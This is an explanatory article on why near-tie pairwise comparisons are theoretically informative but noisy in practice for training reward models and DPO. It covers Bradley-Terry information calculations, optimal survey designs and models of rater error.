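# Near-tie preference comparisons: informative in theory, noisy in practice

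## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and what counts as a near tie

Pairwise comparison measures preference or quality by having a judge look at two items and say which is better. Psychologists have used it since the 1920s, and AI developers now use it to train language models. A rater, either a person or an AI, reads two responses to the same request and picks one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and adjust the model to produce more of what raters pick.

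In some pairs, the rater has little basis for preferring one answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "Name a color of the rainbow" and the answers "red" and "green". Both answers are correct and neither is more helpful. Two raters who have to choose may well pick different answers, and the same rater may well pick differently a week later.

Theory and practice conflict on whether near-tie comparisons are useful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model of these choices, a comparison that could go either way has the highest Fisher information, a measure of how precisely one observation can estimate an unknown quantity, here the difference in quality between the two outputs. By that reasoning, a developer with a limited budget should send raters the close pairs. People who build training sets often conclude the opposite.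 *AIR* (2025) describes pairs with a low score margin as noise and reports better training from pairs whose scores differ by 2 or 3 points. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested its models only on pairs with a "much better" answer, because raters who repeated their judgements after three days were too inconsistent on the "slightly better" ones. Raters may make some kind of error that the Bradley-Terry model leaves out and that does the most damage in close pairs, or the problem may have little to do with raters.

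### From comparisons to rewards

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. The researchers trained a neural network to give the preferred clips higher scores, and the robot then learned by trial and error to earn high scores. About an hour of human judgement was enough to teach it a backflip, a movement nobody had written a formula for.

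Developers of language models do much the same with text. A reward model is a model trained on comparisons to give each output a score, and the language model then learns to write outputs that score well without drifting too far from where it started. The link between scores and choices is the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that each output has a true reward, and call the difference between the rewards of outputs A and B the reward gap, Δ. Then

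P(A beats B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

| Reward gap Δ | Chance that A wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model differs mainly in the shape of the curve. It treats each item's impression on a judge as a draw from a normal distribution, so the choice probability follows a cumulative normal curve rather than a logistic one.

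The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Adding ten to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparing two answers cannot show whether both are excellent or both are poor. The choices also set the unit of reward, since a gap of 1 is defined as the gap at which A wins 73 percent of the time. No natural cut-off marks a gap as small, but at a gap of 0.1, A wins only 52.5 percent of comparisons, and a handful of votes cannot distinguish that from a coin toss.

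To train a reward model, the developer gives it both outputs from each recorded comparison and computes a penalty, −log σ(score of winner − score of loser). The penalty is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if the loser scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model's own probabilities can serve as the reward. An output's reward is higher the more probability the model in training gives it relative to a fixed reference model. Training on each comparison raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, with a larger increase when the model's rewards rank the two in the wrong order.

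The standard penalty uses only which option won, so how a close pair is treated depends partly on the choices raters are given. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters had to pick a winner even if they saw no difference, and then grade how much better it was, down to "negligibly better/ unsure".

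A model can generate far more pairs than raters have time to judge, so developers must choose which ones to label. In active learning, they use the current model to decide which examples raters label next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes two common, opposing rules. Uncertainty sampling selects the pairs on which the reward model is least sure of the winner. Maximum difference sampling selects the pairs with the largest predicted gap, on the assumption that their labels are more reliable. Both rules are meant for learning about preferences, not for picking the output that will please the user now. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, calls these two goals measurement and reward maximization.

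*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a large collection of votes from a site where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. The site's operators concentrated votes on pairs of models with similar performance, where the ranking was least certain. These models are similar on average, but even two equally ranked models can give a user one good answer and one bad one.

### Small gaps, undecided models and split raters

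Strictly, a near tie is a pair whose true reward gap is close to zero, but people also use the term when a model predicts that each response has a 50 percent chance of being preferred, or when raters split. Nobody observes the true gap directly. For "red" and "green" it follows from the request, but for most pairs people infer it from a model's prediction or a count of votes, and both can mislead.

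A model may predict 50 percent only because it has not learned to tell two outputs apart. At the start of DPO training, the model and its reference are usually identical, so every output has the same implied reward and every pair gets a prediction of exactly 50 percent, even a correct proof paired with a page of nonsense. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) notes that this holds at the first update however far apart the two outputs were on the scoring rubric. Uncertainty sampling therefore cannot distinguish between pairs at that stage, and later it selects a mixture of real near ties and pairs that the model has not yet learned to judge.

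Trained models also make the opposite error, predicting a clear winner where people see a tie. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at pairs that most raters had marked as ties. In these pairs, a large public reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, gave the response it scored higher a 76 percent chance of winning on average, compared with 84 percent in pairs where raters agreed on a winner. A developer who used that model to search for predictions near 50 percent would miss many pairs that people regard as even.

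When votes are split, it can also be unclear whose reward the gap refers to. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a population's preference as the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers one output. If half the raters see a gap of +3 between A and B and the other half see a gap of −3, each rater picks their favourite 95 percent of the time, but the overall vote is 50 percent, just as in a near tie. Asking the same people again would reveal the difference. Each rater's independent repeat judgements would match about 91 percent of the time in the divided population, compared with 50 percent if every rater saw a gap of zero.

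Divided populations of this kind are easy to find. In one pair from the data that Zhang and colleagues studied, two answers address whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One lists factors to consider in 356 words, the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person, and raters disagreed over which they wanted. The researchers counted such pairs as showing diverging preferences, and left out pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging preferences appeared in 39 percent of the 10,000 pairs in a dataset called MultiPref. In 11 percent of all pairs, each answer had at least one rater who found it significantly better. The corresponding figures for a second dataset, HelpSteer2, were 24 and 15 percent.

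A reward model that gives each output a single score for all raters can reproduce an even split between two camps only by scoring the outputs equally, which makes the disagreement look like a near tie. But Zhang and colleagues found that, in practice, reward models tend to predict score gaps for disputed pairs about as large as those for pairs on which raters agree.

Votes can also split by chance. MultiPref has four raters per pair. If their judgements are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they split two against two 37.5 percent of the time on a true near tie and 23 percent of the time on a pair with a gap of 1. Adding raters reduces this noise only slowly. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 25 raters per pair to judge answers to open-ended questions. Even with that many, the observed share of votes for an even pair has a standard error of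 10 percentage points, so a share of 60 percent, which the formula would translate into a gap of 0.4, is unremarkable for a pair with no gap.

True near ties can be near-duplicate pairs or trade-off pairs. In a near-duplicate pair, the two outputs are almost the same, so a rater has almost nothing to weigh. For example, when Jiang and colleagues asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model returned the same one, word for word. In a trade-off pair, the outputs differ a great deal but their merits balance, so the rater has plenty to weigh. The two necklace answers would be a trade-off pair for a rater who values thoroughness and brevity equally.

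### Why strong models produce close pairs

DPO usually compares two outputs from the same model, and a model's answers to the same question tend to be similar. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from each of 25 models, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. They measured similarity with sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings lie close together. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to one question exceeded 0.8. Randomly paired answers from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different questions, so their scores only give a sense of the scale. Switching models added limited variety, since answers from two different models still had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

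Two responses can be worded alike and still have a large reward gap. Two solutions to a maths problem, for example, can match line for line until one drops a minus sign. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that, in a widely used set of AI-rated comparisons, the two responses in a pair tended to have closer embeddings when their ratings were further apart. The paper suggests that a weakness of the embedding model may explain this. Either way, similarity scores are poor evidence of how many near ties a dataset contains.

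*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It studies a procedure in which a model repeatedly writes several answers to each prompt, grades them itself, and trains by DPO on its best answer against its worst. Over four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, as scored by a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine, and the two answers also grew more alike. This happened even though the procedure deliberately picks the best and worst answers, because training had improved the worst answers along with the best. When a model already handles most requests competently, two fresh samples will often both be good. On problems that it solves only some of the time, one sample may be right and the other wrong, so the gap stays wide.

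Developers can widen the gaps by changing where the outputs come from. For *Llama 2*, Meta took the two answers from different variants of its model and varied the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to increase diversity. Wang and colleagues took most of their rejected answers from the model as it was before the first round. According to *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), the most direct method is to pair the outputs of a stronger and a weaker model, though two pairs built this way can still differ enormously from each other.

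## How much a comparison reveals under the Bradley-Terry model

Widening the gaps makes wrong labels rare, but a correct label can still add little to what the developer knows. Fisher information measures how much it adds. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, defines it as the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. If the log-likelihood curves sharply around its peak, even slightly wrong values of the unknown quantity fit the data noticeably worse, so the data narrow the quantity down well.

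### The information in one label

Take a pair with reward gap Δ and write p for σ(Δ), the chance that A wins. Let y be 1 if the rater picks A and 0 if the rater picks B. The log-likelihood of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The slope of the logistic function at any point equals p(1 − p). Differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to Δ therefore gives y − p, and differentiating again gives −p(1 − p). The second derivative no longer contains y, so the curvature is the same whichever output wins. The Fisher information of one label about the gap is

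I(Δ) = p(1 − p)

This peaks at 0.25 when p is 50 percent and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain.

*The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) shows that information from independent labels adds up. The total from n labels on one pair is therefore n × p(1 − p). By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can have a variance below the reciprocal of that total. With many labels, the standard estimate comes close to the bound, and its standard error is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)).

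| Reward gap Δ | Chance that A wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 on Δ | Labels for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 400 | neither output is better |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 401 | about 1,080 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 510 | 11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | about 950 | 3 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | about 2,200 | 1 |

Measuring a gap of 3 takes more than five times as many labels as measuring a gap of 0, because the share of votes barely changes with the gap once one output nearly always wins. Increasing the gap from 0 to 0.5 raises A's expected share from 50 to 62 percent, while increasing it from 3 to 3.5 raises that share only from 95 to 97 percent.

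Lopsided votes vary less by chance. With 400 labels, the standard error of A's share is 2.5 percentage points at a tie and 1.1 points at a gap of 3. But one point of share corresponds to 0.04 of gap near a tie and 0.22 of gap near 3, so the labels still measure the gap more precisely near a tie. A developer who wants to know the winning probability itself, however, gets the least precise estimate from 400 labels when the pair is nearly tied.

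### The size of the gap and the better output

An even split between raters can tell a developer a good deal about the size of the gap between two outputs, even though it doesn't show which is better. Suppose 400 raters judge a pair and split 200 to 200. The developer can then place the gap between about −0.2 and +0.2 with 95 percent confidence. That rules out a gap of 1, at which A would have received about 292 votes.

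By contrast, at a gap of 3, one label identifies the better output, A, 95 percent of the time, but even ten labels may reveal little about the size of the gap. All ten will favour A 62 percent of the time, and that result is compatible with a gap of 3, 5 or 50.

The last column of the table shows how quickly the number of labels needed to find the winner rises as the gap shrinks. Near a tie, a majority vote needs about 10.8/Δ² labels to be right 95 percent of the time, so halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed. Over the same range, the information each label gives about the size of the gap stays almost constant.

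Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a learned reward ranks two outputs correctly whenever its estimation error on the gap between them is smaller than the gap itself. An error of 0.15 can reverse the ranking when the gap is 0.1, but even an error of 2 cannot when the gap is 3.

In a simulation with 16 items, researchers replaced the original scores with evenly spaced ones, which kept the order but widened the smallest gaps. They then trained the same kind of network on comparisons from each version. The network learned the order more accurately from the evenly spaced scores, especially when it had few comparisons, and improved most on the pairs with the smallest gaps. The experiment confirms that close pairs are hard to rank, but developers cannot apply the same fix directly because they cannot set the gaps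 in people's preferences. It also does not measure how much a label on a close pair contributes to the rest of the model.

Fisher information also does not reflect what the developer already knows. For example, a model may predict 50 percent for each of two pairs. In the first, the developer knows that the gap is either +3 or −3, with equal probability. In the second, the gap is either +0.1 or −0.1, also with equal probability. Learning for certain which output is better would provide one bit of information for either pair, but a single label provides 0.72 bits for the first and 0.002 bits for the second.

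This second measure is called mutual information. According to Stanford's slides, it is highest for a question that the model is uncertain about but a person can answer clearly. It is lowest when a rater compares an output with itself. A pair that a model predicts at 50 percent is therefore most useful for finding the winner when it is not a near tie.

### Near-duplicates and trade-offs

Developers usually spread labels over many pairs rather than labeling one pair hundreds of times, and they rely on a model to generalize from one pair to others. The simplest such model represents each output as a list of features and computes the output's reward as a weighted sum of them. If w is the unknown list of weights and z is A's features minus B's, then the reward difference Δ is w·z, the sum of each weight times the corresponding feature difference.

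For this model, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the information of one label as a matrix:

I(w) = p(1 − p) zzᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of zzᵀ is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. The formula is exact for a linear reward. For a neural reward model, Shen and colleagues treat the numbers in the last layer before the score as the features. Stanford's slides derive a matrix of the same form for DPO by assuming that a language model behaves like a linear model in its last-layer features.

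A pair is informative only when both factors are large. Shen and colleagues illustrate the first factor with chess, where a game between a world champion and a novice gives little insight into either player's ability. The second factor distinguishes two kinds of near tie that have the same p.

Suppose that reward depends on thoroughness and brevity, each with a weight of 1. In a near-duplicate pair, A is ahead by 0.1 on thoroughness and behind by 0.1 on brevity. In a trade-off pair, A is ahead by 2 on thoroughness and behind by 2 on brevity. Both pairs have a reward gap of zero, and each gap depends only on the difference between the two weights. A label carries 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025 of information about that difference for the near-duplicate pair and 0.25 × 2² = 1 for the trade-off pair. Estimating the difference to a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 40,000 labels on the near-duplicate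 pair but 100 on the trade-off pair. If the two outputs have identical features, the feature difference z is zero and labels carry no information about the weights.

A designer who knows nothing about the weights can ignore the first factor. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) makes the conventional assumption that all options are equally attractive. Then p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every pair, and the information matrix is the same as in ordinary linear regression, where it depends only on the feature differences.

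However, labels on balanced pairs reveal only the ratio between the weights, not their overall size. If thoroughness and brevity both had a weight of 5, each output in the trade-off pair would still have an even chance of being preferred. To learn the overall size, the developer also needs pairs in which one output is better on balance.

Pukdee and colleagues generalize the requirement for variety in z with a measure they call connectivity. Connectivity is high when the comparisons in a dataset can distinguish any two reward functions that would score the outputs of interest differently. In a linear model, it depends on how much the pairs vary in the direction in which they vary least. A dataset containing only trade-off pairs like the one above would therefore have zero connectivity, however large it was.

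The researchers then trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The HH-RLHF model learned larger gaps than the SHP model (10.8 on average against 8.8) but ranked fewer test pairs correctly (74 percent against 78 percent). HH-RLHF had about a fifth of SHP's connectivity to the test data. Training on UltraFeedback itself, which had the largest gaps and less connectivity than SHP, gave the best result, 82 percent. Because the four datasets differ in subject and origin, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of gap size or connectivity, but the results fit the prediction that wide gaps alone are not enough.

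### The 92 percent optimum

With only one feature, no other feature can offset a difference between the two items. The gap is w times z, so the pair ties only when z is zero, and then the label carries no information about w. One label carries z²p(1 − p) of information about w. If w is 1, that is 0.0025 at z = 0.1, 0.197 at z = 1 and 0.166 at z = 5.

To find the peak, set the derivative to zero. This gives

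2 + z(1 − 2p) = 0

and the solution is z ≈ 2.4, where p is about 92 percent and the information is 0.439. At that point about 230 labels estimate the weight to a standard error of 0.1. At z = 0.1 the same precision takes about 40,000.

Transport researchers reached this result in the 1990s. They asked travellers to choose between, for example, a cheap slow journey and an expensive fast one, and analysed the answers with the logit model, which has the Bradley-Terry form when there are two options. Many survey designers included choices between nearly equal options because they believed these were the most informative. Toner, Grant-Muller and colleagues (1998), in *Anything You Can Do, We Can Do Better*, minimised the variance of an estimated weight and derived the same equation, with a gap of ±2.399 and choice probabilities of 0.917 and 0.083. They concluded that choices close to 50/50 are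 not desirable for efficiency.

*Application of Advanced Stated Preference Design Methodology* (Clark and Toner, 1997) includes a worked example in which one person answers nine questions and the ratio of a weight's estimate to its standard error can be at most 1.988. The single-feature formula gives the same limit, since √(9 × 0.439) is 1.988.

A probability of 92 percent is best for learning how large a weight is, but many uses of a reward model don't require knowing that. Doubling every weight doubles every gap but leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. Toner and colleagues draw a similar distinction between forecasting, which needs the weights themselves, and pricing travel time, which needs only the ratio of the time weight to the cost weight.

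The same split appears with any number of features. Information about the overall size of the weights is proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), which peaks when the reward gap Δ is 2.4. Information about their ratios increases with how much the outputs differ in the relevant features, and for a given difference it is greatest at a tie. A developer who will use a reward model only to pick the best of several drafts can therefore learn most from balanced trade-off pairs. If the reward will also be weighed against a penalty for drifting from the original model, the developer needs some lopsided pairs to estimate the overall size of the weights.

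Clark and Toner show how much large trade-offs can improve precision in theory. They assumed that travellers value a minute at 2 pence and used a computer to search for efficient questions. One resulting design included a choice of whether to pay 1,466 pence to save 721 minutes. The gap in that question was still about 2.4, because the cost and the saving nearly cancelled, but the design as a whole measured the value of time 23 times as precisely as the original survey. Few travellers could save twelve hours on a journey, so Clark and Toner recommended limits. With differences of at most 100 pence and 50 minutes, the improvement in precision fell to about 50 percent.

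When the aim is to estimate all the weights together, the best probability lies between 92 and 50 percent. A common criterion, D-optimality, maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights. Suppose that a designer sets all features but one at fixed, uncorrelated levels and adjusts the last to produce any desired gap. With K weights to estimate, the determinant is proportional to

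Δ² [p(1 − p)]ᴷ

The best winning probability falls from 92 percent for one weight to 82 percent for two, 67 percent for eight and about 52 percent for a thousand. Each extra weight adds another factor of p(1 − p), which is largest for close pairs, while Δ² appears only once because the weights have only one overall size. For a reward model with thousands of features, this supports the advice to label close pairs, provided that their outputs differ greatly.

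All these optima depend on the weights that the labels are collected to estimate. Statisticians call such designs locally optimal, meaning optimal for one assumed set of values. Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, argue that survey researchers can usually predict at least the direction in which price affects choices and should use that knowledge. The assumed values need not be exact. Toner and colleagues calculated that a three-feature design aimed at 92 percent would estimate the weights 48 to 106 percent more precisely than a standard design if the assumed values were right, and 19 to 83 percent more precisely if the true weights were twice as large.

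### What a wrong label costs

A label can also serve an immediate choice, such as which of two answers to show a user. Stanford's distinction between measurement and reward maximization matters here, because the best pair to label for one purpose can be nearly worthless for the other. If the developer shows whichever output the rater picks, the loss from a mistake is the reward gap. The chance of a mistake is 1 − σ(Δ), so the expected loss is

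Δ(1 − σ(Δ))

| Reward gap Δ | Chance that the label is wrong | Expected loss from trusting it | Expected loss from choosing at random | Gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| 1.3 | 21% | 0.278 | 0.650 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.238 | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.142 | 1.500 | 1.358 |

The expected loss from mistaken labels peaks at a gap of about 1.3, where mistakes are still fairly common and large enough to matter. On a near tie, the label is wrong almost half the time, but the options are so close that a mistake does almost no harm and a correct label adds almost no value. A developer who has no other use for the answer therefore has little reason to pay a rater to choose between "red" and "green".

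Training changes this, because a label on one pair affects decisions about others. In the earlier example, thoroughness and brevity have equal weights. A developer who mistakenly believes brevity counts twice as much will reject an output that is ahead by 3 on thoroughness and behind by 2 on brevity, calculating a gap of −1 when the true gap is +1. Labels on balanced trade-off pairs would correct the weights and prevent this error, even though the raters' choices on those pairs would have made no difference to the users who saw the winning answers.

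### Assumptions behind the numbers

These calculations assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when it is wrong, training produces the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the real choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the model and 6.6 points when they did not. More labels shrink the standard error in both cases, but they cannot remove the error caused by using the wrong model.

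The calculations also assume that labels are independent. They may not be, because one rater's labels can all reflect the same tastes, and many raters can share a bias. If the labels on a pair have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, 400 of them estimate the vote share about as precisely as 19 independent labels. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews models that allow for such dependence and notes that little work had been done on how their estimates behave in large samples.

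Finally, the noise scale s must be known and equal for all pairs. If the choice probability is σ(Δ/s), the information about Δ is p(1 − p)/s². Doubling s from 1 to 2 cuts the information at a tie from 0.25 to 0.0625 and raises the number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 from 400 to 1,600. Scarpa and Rose include the noise scale in their choice model, where it appears only in combination with the weights, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a rater has weak preferences or noisy judgement. If s is the same for every pair, not knowing its value affects only the unit of reward, and the comparison between close and distant pairs still holds.

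A field trial by Toner and colleagues suggests that s can vary with the questions. In 1996 they asked staff at the University of Leeds to choose between parking options that differed in permit cost, time spent searching for a space and walking time. In the trial, 121 people answered a standard questionnaire and 152 others answered one designed around the 92 percent rule. Adjusted for group size, estimates of the three weights from the new questionnaire were 4 to 47 percent more precise, below the predicted 48 to 106 percent.

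The weights estimated from the new questionnaire were also only 30 to 41 percent as large, as they would be if the noise scale were two or three times as high. The researchers had expected less noise, because the options were further apart and should have been easier to compare. They suggested that people may have had trouble with unrounded figures or not taken extreme options seriously. The groups consisted of different people, so the trial cannot establish the cause, but the questions with wider gaps seem to have drawn noisier answers here.

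## Changeable preference or rater mistake: two explanations of split votes

The noisier answers in the Leeds parking trial could mean that people misjudged the options, or that they had no settled view on how much a shorter walk was worth. The Bradley-Terry formula fits either case because it gives the probability that raters choose option A over option B, without specifying why choices vary. Stochastic preference means that preferences themselves vary between people or occasions, while evaluator mistake means that there is a right answer and the rater sometimes misses it.

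A 60–40 vote for output A over output B means different things under the two explanations. If preferences vary, the 60 percent share is the quantity to learn, and the votes for B are as correct as the votes for A. If raters make mistakes, A is probably the better output and the votes for B are wrong.

### When preferences vary

Random utility models treat an output's reward as something that changes from one judgement to the next. Write U_A and U_B for the two rewards at the moment of choice. The rater picks the higher one, so

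P(A beats B) = P(U_A > U_B)

Thurstone's model has this form. If the draws are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, A wins with probability Φ(Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and Δ is the difference between the average rewards. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, the probability is exactly σ(Δ). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 by giving each option a positive weight v, so that A wins with probability v_A/(v_A + v_B). This equals σ(Δ) when each weight is e raised to the power of the reward.

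Random utility does not require numerical rewards. *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959) assigns probabilities to rankings instead. Three outputs A, B and C have six possible rankings, and the chance that A beats B is the total probability of the three that place A above B.

One person's ranking can change from one decision to the next. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, assumes that each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for each decision. A rater might want a thorough answer in the morning and a short one in the evening. Rankings can also differ between people. In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden describes a population with a range of tastes, in which the costs and other features of the options determine the tipping point where people switch. Every person in such a population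 may be perfectly consistent, and the choice looks random only because the developer does not know whose taste the next label will reflect.

Under these models, a 50 percent split means that half the draws favour each output. Raters don't have to be indifferent, and no label is wrong, because each records what a rater preferred at the time.

### When raters make mistakes

Economists usually infer preferences from choices, on the principle "I choose what I prefer", as the economist Kirby Nielsen puts it in Caltech's *Mistakes and Rethinking Behavioral Economics*. Mistake models instead assume a fixed ranking that choices sometimes don't reflect.

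In a Fechner model, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, the rater's perception is blurred. The rater perceives the reward gap plus a random error, and picks A if the total is positive. With logistic errors, this gives

P(A beats B) = σ(Δ/s)

where s is the noise scale. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, point out that this pattern is familiar from tasks with a right answer, such as judging which of two lines is longer. People make more errors as the lengths get closer, and at an exact tie they pick each line half the time.

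Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, describe the drift diffusion model, a common account of how such errors arise. In this model, the rater gathers evidence in small steps. Each step adds αΔ plus random noise to a running total, where α is a constant. The rater chooses A when the total reaches +b and B when it reaches −b. If the steps are very small and the noise has unit variance, the chance of choosing A is σ(2bαΔ), so the noise scale is 1/(2bα). A rater who waits for more evidence has a higher b and makes fewer errors, but at a tie the chance of choosing A is 50 percent however long the rater waits.

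A tremble is a slip that has nothing to do with how close the options are. Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used this kind of error to compare theories of how people choose between gambles. With a flip rate of ε,

P(A beats B) = 1 − ε if A is better, and ε if B is better

If the error rate ε is 10 percent, raters pick the better output 90 percent of the time, whether it is ahead by 0.1 or by 10. At an exact tie, neither output is better, so the model needs another rule, such as a coin toss, to make a prediction.

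In a threshold model, the rater cannot notice small differences at all. Luce's 1956 theory of semiorders is the classic version. If the threshold is τ, the rater picks the better output whenever the gap exceeds τ and sees no difference otherwise. Someone who must choose anyway can only guess, so

P(A beats B) = 1 if Δ > τ, 0 if Δ < −τ, and 50 percent in between

According to *Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018), the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen introduced a threshold in 1936 for consumers who could not immediately tell which of two options was better. He thought the standard theory of exact preferences would hold only if people had a long time to choose.

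Thresholds produce a pattern that no consistent ranking with ties can produce. Suppose that three outputs have rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. The rater sees no difference between the first and second, or between the second and third, but prefers the third to the first. We can infer that the second is better than the first because the rater prefers the third to the first but not to the second. A direct comparison of the first and second could never show this.

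| Model | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility with Gumbel draws | 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Fechner, noise scale 1 | 50% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Tremble, flip rate 10% | no prediction | 90% | 90% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Blurred perception and trembles differ most at small gaps, so close pairs could help tell them apart if the developer knew which output was slightly better. *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) compared the two using lottery choices from 80 people, who had each answered the same 100 questions twice, several days apart. It combined each type of error with nine theories of what people want from a lottery, and fitted every combination to each person separately.

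The tremble model generally fitted better, but the blurred-valuation model described many individuals better. The best error model also depended on the theory paired with it. This is expected because a wrong assumption about what someone wants makes some of their deliberate choices look like slips. A developer who assumes one kind of error for all raters is therefore likely to misdescribe many of them.

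### The same curve from both explanations

Random utility and Fechner models share a row of numbers in the table because they lead to the same inequality. The rater picks A if

Δ + e > 0

In a random utility model, e is a temporary change in what the rater wants, while in a Fechner model it is an error in judging what they want. If e follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, both models give a winning probability of σ(Δ).

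Raters whose preferences never change can produce the same curve. Suppose each rater sees a personal gap of Δ + e, where e is now a fixed taste, and always picks A when that gap is positive. If e has the same logistic distribution across raters, the share who pick A is again σ(Δ).

With one label per pair, each from a different rater, the developer sees only wins and losses. Their probabilities are the same whether the curve describes changing moods, misjudgements or settled differences in taste. With a million more pairs collected in the same way, the developer could estimate the curve precisely but still not tell which of the three it describes.

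### Near ties do not expose a careless rater

A developer might hope to find out separately which raters are careless, and then treat only their labels as mistakes. Near ties are no use for this. Write β for a rater's reliability, which is 1/s, so that the chance of choosing A is

p = σ(βΔ)

This has the same form as the model with a single feature, with β in place of the weight and Δ in place of the feature difference. One label therefore carries

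I(β) = Δ²p(1 − p)

of Fisher information about reliability. At a tie, Δ is zero and so is the information. The most careful rater and one who clicks at random both choose A half the time.

On 20 pairs with a gap of 0.1, a careful rater with a reliability of 3 will pick the better output about 11 times, and a careless rater with a reliability of 0.3 will pick it about 10 times, a difference that chance easily hides. On 20 pairs with a gap of 2, they will pick it about 20 and 13 times. As with a single weight, the most informative gap for a rater whose reliability is 1 is about 2.4.

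Near ties are equally poor at revealing flips. If a Bradley-Terry rater's labels are also reversed at a rate of ε, the chance that A wins becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

When two responses are tied, raters choose each one 50 percent of the time whatever the flip rate ε, because reversing a fair coin toss produces another fair coin toss. If the true flip rate is 10 percent, estimating it with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 58 labels at a preference gap of 3 and about 40,000 at a gap of 0.1.

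Distinguishing blur from flips requires pairs with different gaps. On pairs with a gap of 2, a rater with a reliability of 0.5 and no flips picks the better output 73 percent of the time, and so does a rater with a reliability of 1 and a flip rate of 20 percent. On pairs with a gap of 6, the first rater picks the better output 95 percent of the time and the second only 80 percent. All these calculations require knowing the gaps at least roughly.

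### What a second round of labels would show

Other kinds of data can separate the explanations. Suppose 100 raters judge a pair and split 50 to 50. They may form two groups with opposite preferences, with gaps of +3 and −3 as in the earlier example. They may all be indifferent. Or they may all have guessed without reading, when each would have preferred A by 3 after reading.

If the same people judge the pair again a week later, the total will be close to 50–50 in every case, but the individual choices will differ.

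| Cause of the split | Raters who repeat their choice | Correct choices on 100 other pairs with a known gap of 3 | Votes for A if everyone reads carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 91 | 95 | 50 |
| True indifference | 50 | 95 | 50 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 95 |

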